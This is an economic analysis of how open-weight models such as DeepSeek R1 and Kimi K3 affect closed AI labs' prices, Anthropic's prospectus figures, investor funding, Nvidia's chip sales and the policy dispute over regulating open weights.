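Banks, hospitals and public bodies may also need a supplier that they can audit and hold liable. An American company hosting a Chinese model can offer some of that without sending the customer's data to China. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed their data would go to China, or that using an open model would expose it to competitors. Customers who stay with closed labs because of such misunderstandings may leave once they learn more, which makes them a less secure source of income than customers who stay for a contract.

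Reliability can justify a high price even for a customer with no switching costs. In Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst at the data company PitchBook includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of a finished task:

cost per finished task = (c + F(1 − p)) / p

Here c is the price of one attempt, p is the chance that it succeeds, and F is what a failure costs in staff time. Rolfes assumes that a task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens and that a failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 an attempt, so a finished task costs $2.56 if the model succeeds 90% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs only $0.13 an attempt, but a finished task costs $5.83 if the model succeeds 75% of the time.

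By the same formula, an open rival such as K3, which would cost $0.36 an attempt at Moonshot's prices, would have to succeed about 89% of the time to match Opus. A model that cost nothing to run would still need 87%. If a failure costs only $1, as it might in drafting or internal search, the free model needs 56%. The example explains how a closed lab can keep a large premium on difficult work while losing easy work to models that are only a little worse. It doesn't prove that Opus is the better buy, because Rolfes assumed the success rates instead of measuring them.

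Some customers have still switched to open-weight models. Taboga cites a CNBC report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) reports that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, adopted Kimi K2 for his daily work. One developer quoted by Taboga estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

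The size of a company's model bill probably matters most in whether it switches. Suppose switching costs $500,000 in engineering and testing, and the open model is 80% cheaper. A company that spends $100,000 a year on models would need more than six years to recover the cost, while one that spends $5 million would need less than two months. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to leave, and closed labs lose the most revenue when they do. Lindy fits this pattern, but a few cases can't show how common switching is.

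### Did closed labs cut their prices?

Closed labs seldom change the price of a model already on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open ones. Anthropic charged the same $3 for input and $15 for output for three successive Sonnet models. Competition therefore shows up mainly in the launch prices of new models.

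The table lists the main changes since R1. To make them comparable, it combines input and output prices using Tunguz's assumption that 90% of tokens are input.

| Date | Model and price per million tokens (input / output) | Compared with | Change in combined price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini, $1.10 / $4.40 | o1-mini | $3.90 to $1.43 |
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI o3, $2 / $8 | the same model before the cut | $13.00 to $2.60 |
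| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5, $1.25 / $10 | o3 | $2.60 to $2.13 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, $5 / $25 | Opus 4.1 | $21.00 to $7.00 |
| In force by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 / $30 | GPT-5 | $2.13 to $7.50 |
| In force by July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, $10 / $50 | Opus 4.8 | $7.00 to $14.00 |

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, at twice R1's price. OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024 and promised it for the end of January, so R1 did not prompt the release. R1 may have influenced the price, but a small new model was likely to be cheap to serve anyway.

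The 80% cut in o3's price is the clearest reduction, because the model stayed the same. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving, which explains how the company could afford it but not why it passed the saving on to customers. Rolfes estimates that serving costs fall two- to threefold with each generation of models, and o3's price fell fivefold, so part of the cut may have come out of OpenAI's margin.

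Competition from closed models explains OpenAI's price cut for o3 and its pricing of GPT-5 better than competition from open models does. On the same combined measure, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.13 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 cost $0.71. OpenAI cut o3's price to close to Gemini's but kept it at more than three times R1's. Two months later, it launched GPT-5 at the same price as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheap open models may still have been one reason for Google's low price.

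Anthropic's November 2025 price cut for Opus looks similar. It came six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro at $2 and $12 per million input and output tokens, and Opus still cost several times as much as any leading open model. The new model may also have been cheaper to serve, but Anthropic has not published its serving costs.

In 2026, by contrast, prices rose. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Sol costs more than three times as much as GPT-5. Fable 5 and Sol are more capable than those models and perhaps more expensive to run, but labs under severe pressure from open models would have struggled to raise their top prices at all. The price of the most expensive widely used models has fallen by less than a third in eighteen months of open competition, from the combined $19.50 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview when R1 appeared to $14.00 for Fable 5.

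The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests that competition caused one large drop in the price of a given score on a science test. It also finds that open models offer the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models lead at the high end. A closed lab can therefore charge a high price for its newest abilities only for a short time.

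Closed labs have also released cheap models of their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 and $6, or $1.50 on the combined measure, slightly less than the $1.70 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Rolfes interprets this as a way for OpenAI to win price-sensitive customers while still charging a premium for Sol. The responses to K3 that Taboga described were also new models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, rather than price cuts on existing ones.

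## What company accounts show about margins, funding and chip demand

A closed lab can lose token share and still make more money, so its accounts are a better test than token share of whether open-weight rivals have hurt it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published full accounts until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added the results for July to September. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so that quarter includes eleven weeks of competition with it.

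### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the company's computing costs, and Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the original filing, gives its operating result for the first half of the year. The first-quarter cost and loss in the table are calculated by subtraction.

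| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

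Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Each dollar spent on computing brought in less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but more than in the first and far more than in 2025, when computing cost 160% of revenue.

Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, but its adjusted operating profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

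Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is an even poorer guide to the business. Most of it comes from notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. When the company's value rises, Anthropic records a larger debt to those investors, so the loss mainly reflects a rise in its value.

None of these figures is a gross margin, because the computing expense covers training and research as well as serving customers. If 60% of the second quarter's computing expense went to serving customers, serving cost 29% of revenue and the gross margin was 71%. If the lab then trained more in the third quarter and serving's share fell to 50%, serving still cost 29% of revenue and the gross margin was unchanged. The fall from $2.08 to $1.72 could therefore reflect thinner margins, more research or both.

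### How much could open-weight rivals explain?

Anthropic attributes the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of computing that it bought under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. To keep revenue at $2.08 per dollar of computing, Anthropic would have had to spend roughly $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. Short-term computing explains the whole difference if the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. That implies a premium of about 50%, which is believable because accelerators were scarce at the time.

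Lower prices explain much less. Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same sales at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and each dollar of computing would have brought in $1.78 instead of $1.72. That six-cent difference is about a sixth of the fall from $2.08.

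Open-weight rivals may have caused some of those reductions, but closed rivals were cutting prices too. Nolan suggests that the $600 million may reflect competitors' price cuts, but does not single out open models. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts for developers as aggressive. It also notes that the closed GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August, when Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. By the autumn, Anthropic was charging $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, a fifth less than for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10, a third less than Anthropic had long charged for its Sonnet models.

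Open models could also have taken customers from Anthropic even if its prices didn't change. American hosts such as Fireworks sell access to K3 from servers in the United States and don't keep customers' data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Losing customers would slow Anthropic's growth more than it would lower its revenue per dollar of computing, because the lab needs less computing when it serves fewer customers.

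Anthropic's accounts contain one hint that some large customers may have moved work to cheaper models. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their spending in the third quarter was about 50% above its quarterly average for the first half, while other customers' spending was about 130% above its own average. Large customers have the most to gain from switching to a cheaper model. But the five largest may not have been the same companies throughout, and Sacra sees their falling share as a sign of wider adoption.

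Several other things went wrong for Anthropic at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period of weaker model quality. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, worried about how Fable retains their data, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Some people also think business use dips in the summer. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customer access to both models until the government lifted the restrictions.

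The purchase of expensive capacity is evidence against a large loss of customers, because a lab with idle accelerators would have had little reason to pay a premium for more, unless it wanted them for training. The timing also fits poorly with such a loss, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, while closed models lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier spent roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who had left. That measure compares spending a year apart, though, so a few weeks of departures would barely change it.

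Open-weight models may also have raised Anthropic's costs. Companies that host or run them need accelerators, often the same kinds that Anthropic rents, and their demand helps push up the price of short-term capacity. Nobody has measured this effect. Open-weight rivals probably reduced Anthropic's pricing power somewhat in the third quarter, but expensive computing and stronger closed rivals explain more of what happened.

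### Risk factors and fixed commitments

A prospectus has to list the main risks to the business. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that outsiders have tried to copy or distil its models and may keep trying, including by systematically querying its service. Anthropic says this could make its models less distinctive, let competitors launch products at lower cost, and spread Claude's capabilities without its safety controls. It also warns that strict regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries develop and release products faster.

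Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A lab that believes this has a reason to hurry regardless of what open-weight developers do.

Risk factors are weak evidence of actual harm because companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings about copying include no estimate of lost sales, but they do confirm that Anthropic regards distillation as a threat to its income as well as to security.

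Anthropic's spending commitments make any fall in prices more dangerous. By November, it had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with roughly half due before 2031. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If an open rival forced prices down by 10% and use did not rise, Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion a year in revenue and still owe the same amount for capacity. It would have to cover the shortfall by cutting spending on research, staff or safety work, or by drawing on its savings.

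Those savings are large for now. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operations had generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's finances are much harder to determine. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, a SemiAnalysis article published eight days before K3's release, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. This figure is approximate because the two estimates come from different firms and may not refer to the same week.

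Brookhart and colleagues call OpenAI "money-burning" and cite reports that it had postponed its listing until 2027, so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus. OpenAI may be under more pressure from open-weight models than Anthropic, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and many of them could be content with a slightly weaker model. It may equally be losing money because it is spending heavily on growth. Without published accounts, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

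The same article predicted that Anthropic's third-quarter profit would exceed $1 billion. Adjusted profit was well above that figure but unadjusted profit was well below it, so the result doesn't clearly show that Anthropic fell short of expectations from before K3.

### Investors and the labs' funding

Anthropic's fundraising suggests that the threat open-weight rivals pose to closed labs' profits has not led investors to put in less money. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, about five weeks after the market's reaction to DeepSeek R1, and its valuation has risen in every round since.

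| Date | Amount raised | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 (stock-market listing) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion |

WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reports that the May round valued Anthropic above OpenAI, which had been worth $852 billion in March. Both valuations predate K3, so of these deals, only the November listing tests investors' appetite after K3.

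Anthropic planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November. Eight days later, it set the price at $83, above that range (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American share indices had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

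By then, buyers could read about the slower growth, the operating loss and the threat of copying, and they had seen four months of K3 and two weeks of its successor, K3.1 Pro. They still valued Anthropic at 55% more than investors had in May. Raising $10 billion would have diluted existing owners' stakes by about 1% in May and 0.7% in November, so funding became cheaper for Anthropic after K3.

No comparison can rule out that the valuation would have been even higher without open-weight competition. Some of Anthropic's investors also have other interests in the company. Google, for example, is both a competitor and one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing, so part of the money it invests comes back to it as sales.

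Before the listing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gave a reason investors might discount the threat from open models. It estimated that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while a large company's cost of removing Claude Code from its systems does not fade in the same way. Investors who accept that argument are buying Anthropic for its customer relationships and expect the model to lose its lead.

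Open-weight developers have raised much less money. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in 2026, before K3's release. Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list at a valuation of about $30 billion, less than half of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

The funding record gives no sign that a shortage of money forced Anthropic to cut safety work in 2026. By Mowshowitz's count in October, it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. A high share price doesn't show how much of that money its managers choose to spend on safety. A smaller closed lab without Anthropic's access to investors could run short of money and have to cut safety work.

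### Chip sales after R1 and K3

Nvidia's sales kept growing after R1, despite investors' fears in January 2025. Its revenue was about $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025, the first full quarter after R1, and about $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

Nvidia's newest quarterly figures cover the thirteen weeks from 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, to 25 October. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Gross margin was 74.8%, almost the same as in the previous quarter, so Nvidia did not have to cut prices to sell more.

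The big technology companies did not cut their investment plans after R1 either. On the last trading day before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta announced plans to invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and in April it raised the range to $64–72 billion. About a week after the fall, Alphabet announced plans to invest $75 billion, well above its 2024 spending.

Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies are a useful guide to what those companies spent in the months after K3. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, puts these sales at $60.1 billion. That figure and the growth rates in the filing imply a rise of about 70% in a year. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195% to $47.5 billion. This second group includes companies that host open-weight models or run them privately, but also clouds that rent capacity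 to closed labs, so its faster growth is consistent with a boom in open models but doesn't prove there was one.

Much of the equipment Nvidia delivered after K3 had been ordered earlier. Its commitments to its own suppliers cover parts for later deliveries, and they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. Nvidia evidently expected to need many more parts, even with K3 on the market.

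Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, up 12%, but that quarter has fourteen weeks, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. It also expects its gross margin to drop to 71–72%, perhaps because Vera Rubin, its new generation of accelerators, costs more to make at first. There is no particular reason to connect either figure with open-weight models.

Nvidia's results also call for some caution for other reasons. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an investigation of Nvidia's accounting by the US securities regulator. Nvidia also finances some of its customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes a deal under which OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips in return for support. Such sales reflect Nvidia's willingness to fund customers as well as what those customers would buy with their own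 money.

### Why cheaper AI can increase demand for chips

In economics, a rebound effect occurs when a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that some or all of the saving disappears. Demand for AI chips is the number of tokens multiplied by the chip time each token takes. A more efficient model reduces the chip time per token, but its lower price increases the number of tokens.

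The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists measure as an elasticity. With an elasticity of ε, cutting the price in half multiplies use by 2^ε. It also matters why the price fell. A new model may need less chip time per token, or published weights may remove the developer's markup and leave the chip time unchanged. For a price that falls by half, the two causes have these effects:

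| Elasticity | Use of AI | Chip demand if each token takes half the chip time | Chip demand if only the markup falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | +41% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | +100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | +183% |

Making a model more efficient raises chip demand only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, but when competition removes a markup, any increase in use requires more chips. An open release can therefore hurt a closed lab and help a chipmaker at the same time. Suppose a closed model costs $2 per million tokens to serve and sells for $10, and an open equivalent brings the price down to $2. With an elasticity of 0.5, use and hardware spending both rise to 2.2 times their former levels, while total spending on models falls by 55%.

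Nobody has a reliable estimate of elasticity for AI as a whole. The 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated on OpenRouter describes how customers move between hosts of the same model. A host that gains tokens this way may be taking them from another host, without changing total chip use.

Nvidia's rising sales are consistent with a strong rebound, but they don't establish one. Models became far more capable between 2025 and 2026, and people began using them for long coding tasks that consume huge numbers of tokens. That would have raised demand for chips even if no developer had published its weights. To isolate the effect of open releases, an analyst would need to know how many chips customers would have bought without them, and there is no similar market without open-weight models to compare against.

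Sales figures are even less informative during a shortage. Suppose customers want 150,000 accelerators in a quarter and Nvidia can make only 100,000. If an efficient open model reduced demand to 120,000, Nvidia would still sell all 100,000, but the queue would be shorter. Rental prices and waiting times would change sooner than revenue. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity suggests that the queue was still long in the third quarter of 2026.

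Nvidia more than doubled its quarterly revenue in the eighteen months after January 2025. This rules out the most pessimistic forecast from that month, that R1 would cause demand for accelerators to collapse.

### Why Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia has begun to finance open-weight models. In August 2026, it agreed to pay $6 billion to license the technology that the start-up Poolside uses to build models, and to hire more than 100 of its engineers. It also agreed to invest $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia wanted an American open-weight model that could compete with DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026).

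The example of the vanishing markup shows why Nvidia, which sells the chips that models need, gains when models are cheap and widely used, even if nobody profits from the models themselves. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Tao, also argues that wider use means more training and serving, and therefore more demand for chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would recover the $6 billion licence fee from $8 billion of additional sales, which is less than 2% of a year's revenue at its current rate. A closed lab that gave away a model of the same quality would have no chip sales from which to recover the cost.

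Open models may also make Nvidia less dependent on a few very large customers. Google designs its own accelerators, and Anthropic has committed at least $121 billion to Google's cloud and has a small team working on its own chip. By contrast, a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is a new buyer of hardware, and will often choose Nvidia's. Tao cites a Bloomberg report that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase had adopted Chinese models hosted on local servers.

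Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the deal as a response to Chinese success. Nvidia's commitment may be temporary. Chen considers it a defensive move that Nvidia could drop once the pressure from Chinese models eases. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who argued for the strategy in an open letter, has since stepped down as chief executive. But Nvidia also reported in its November results that it had agreed to buy the model-sharing website Hugging Face, so its interest in open models may continue without him.

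A rival that Nvidia finances is harder for closed labs to outlast than a start-up that has to make money from its models. The analyst interviewed by Morningstar expects such a rival to make basic models cheaper and put pressure on Anthropic's prices. However, Nvidia has a reason not to ruin the closed labs, because they and the cloud providers that serve them buy a large share of its accelerators.

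### Shortages at open-weight developers

Open-weight developers have had trouble serving the customers they attract, as Moonshot showed when it paused new subscriptions after releasing K3. 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, reported that users of DeepSeek's free app and website noticed new limits on conversation length, daily use and message size in November 2026. The reason given was a lack of computing power.

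American export controls on advanced chips probably make this worse for Chinese developers. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre accelerators to China in its forecast, so even a large rise in demand from Moonshot or DeepSeek would add little to its reported revenue.

Because K3's weights are open, customers who can't get it from Moonshot can turn to another host, but other hosts need accelerators too. If a shortage doubles the rent for a server, the lowest price a host can profitably charge also doubles, so the cap an open model places on a closed lab's prices rises with the price of computing. While capacity is scarce, a closed lab that has secured its accelerators under long contracts has some protection from open-weight competition.

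Scarce computing also makes safety testing more expensive for a closed lab. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $172 million on average for every $100 million it spent on computing, and revenue per dollar must have been higher for the computing that directly served customers. If a lab has customers waiting for capacity and uses it to test a model for longer, the lab loses those sales and still pays the rent.

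## What labs, chipmakers and researchers say about the pressure

A lab's accounts don't explain why its managers released a model early or tested it for longer. For that, outsiders have to rely on public statements, and nearly everyone who has made one has something to gain from it. The statements also tend to merge three separate claims:

- Open-weight models can be misused, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the file.
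- Open-weight models take revenue from closed labs.
- Open-weight models make closed labs less careful, because the labs rush or skimp on testing to stay ahead.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. An open-weight model could help someone attack a hospital's computers without taking customers from Anthropic, and a lab could lose customers without dropping any safety tests. Only the claim about carelessness concerns closed labs' safety spending.

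### Two reactions to DeepSeek R1

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought investors had misread R1. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's base model was also weaker than the best American ones, which he counted as another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's reported $6 million was on trend at best.

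Amodei didn't expect cheaper training to reduce spending. He argued that greater ability is so valuable that labs put any savings into smarter models. Investment plans and chip sales over the following two years support his argument. He also expected that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models for only a short time. That prediction has held up less well, since several open-weight developers were within months of the frontier in late 2026.

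In his essay, Amodei declined to discuss whether DeepSeek threatened Anthropic, beyond saying that many claims of a threat were greatly overstated. He had reason to reassure people, because investors were weeks away from setting a new valuation for Anthropic. He also argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of his competitors. The essay is about costs and national power, and he did not claim that R1 would make American labs less careful.

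Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, warned that a closer race is usually bad for safety. In VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said that cheaper and more powerful systems make misuse easier, and that countries trying to outpace each other might overlook safety. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, reports Bengio's concern about unchecked investment in computing power. Ledeatte (2025), in *DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence*, also expected competition after DeepSeek to speed up progress at the expense of safety.

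Bengio had no model sales to protect, although he was about to present an international report on AI safety and wanted governments to act on it. His reasoning matches the economic model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. But it was a forecast, and not everyone agreed. An article in Lawfare argued that the closer two countries are in a contest over powerful military technology, the more sense it makes for them to cooperate. That may be true of governments, which can sign treaties, but labs that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, as some of their employees have pointed out.

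### The dispute after Kimi K3

The day after K3's release, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for federal approval of new models (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks also attacked safeguards, calling "woke lobotomized models" the enemy of American competitiveness (Fortune, 2026).

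An open release could therefore affect safety without changing a lab's income, if officials cite it to demand less testing or weaker safeguards. It is unclear whether any lab loosened a safeguard in response to Sacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports Amodei's argument that a developer can't revoke access to published weights, update their safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI warned about distillation and wanted a national system for evaluating new models quickly. Closed labs would also benefit commercially if the government examined open models more closely.

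cloudmagazin (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He accepted that they spread AI about as fast as closed models do, but argued that they slow the development of better models. If a free model soon matches every advance, investors have less reason to pay for the next training run.

Ball's argument restates the simple economic model of racing, and it implies the opposite of Bengio's warning. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that investors haven't been discouraged so far. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that backs start-ups that use open models, called Ball's remark "a stupid thing to say".

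Nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off the open models they build on, and Newcomer reports that many users feared paying far higher prices without the Chinese ones. These customers had an interest in exaggerating, but their fear is some evidence that open models limit what closed labs can charge.

### The open-weights letter of 24 July

On 24 July, a group of companies led by Microsoft and Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The signatories argue that:

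- Open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders, which lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.
- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since someone could breach them, or they could fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

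They concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

On competition, the signatories in effect argue that open models threaten closed labs' revenue, and they present this as a benefit. On safety, they say that more people can examine an open model and find its faults. Mowshowitz objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that this reasoning holds for open-source software but mostly not for open weights. The safety argument concerns the safety of open models and of society as a whole, and doesn't address how closed labs respond to open models.

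Most of the signatories have a plain commercial interest in open weights:

| Signatories | What they could gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | more customers for hardware |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Fireworks AI, Together AI | income from hosting models |
| Meta, Mistral, Poolside | freedom to publish their own models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | cheaper models for the start-ups they fund |
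| DoorDash, Coinbase, Uber | lower bills for AI |
| Hugging Face | more use of its model-sharing site |

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, also counts academics like himself among the interested parties, because their research depends on open models. He works for Google DeepMind as well, and says he deliberately avoids discussing Google.

Google and OpenAI signed late, over the weekend of 25–26 July. By 2 August the letter had 235 corporate signatories (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The two labs' signatures are weak evidence of how much they feared open rivals. Signing did not commit OpenAI to publishing any weights, and it already had an open model of its own. Mowshowitz considers the late signatures an easy way to avoid criticism.

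### Amodei's reply of 27 July

Anthropic still refused to sign, and its critics accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website on the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect American labs from competition, but said criminals and hostile governments would ignore it.

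His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. It doesn't matter for this whether the government publishes the weights. His second concern is the use of powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with the chance that the models themselves behave dangerously. He proposed three measures:

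1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, while exempting weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

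All three measures would probably help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a testing requirement could delay or stop a rival's open release. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that it was charging premium prices for closed models. But Amodei had argued for chip controls before R1 appeared, so he did not adopt that position in response to K3. Mandatory testing would also require Anthropic to spend time and money on every frontier model it releases.

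A testing requirement could still effectively ban the most capable open models, because a model with dangerous abilities and safeguards that anyone can remove may be unable to pass. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he finds Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The Decoder cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that open models are only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Amodei responds that tests should determine whether an open model is too dangerous, and that new training methods may make open weights safer.

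### Do safety arguments protect large labs?

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of self-interest since well before K3. In October 2025, he said it was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies get the government to write rules in their favour. Sacks alleges that Anthropic wants rules too burdensome for start-ups and open-weight developers to comply with.

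Amodei replied in an August 2026 post that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and others apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks answered that any regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

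The exemptions are a good answer for small start-ups, but they don't help developers of near-frontier open models, which would exceed any sensible capability threshold. Of all open developers, these also threaten closed labs most. A rule could be fair on safety grounds and still protect Anthropic's sales. The best way to judge it would be whether it also stops unsafe closed models.

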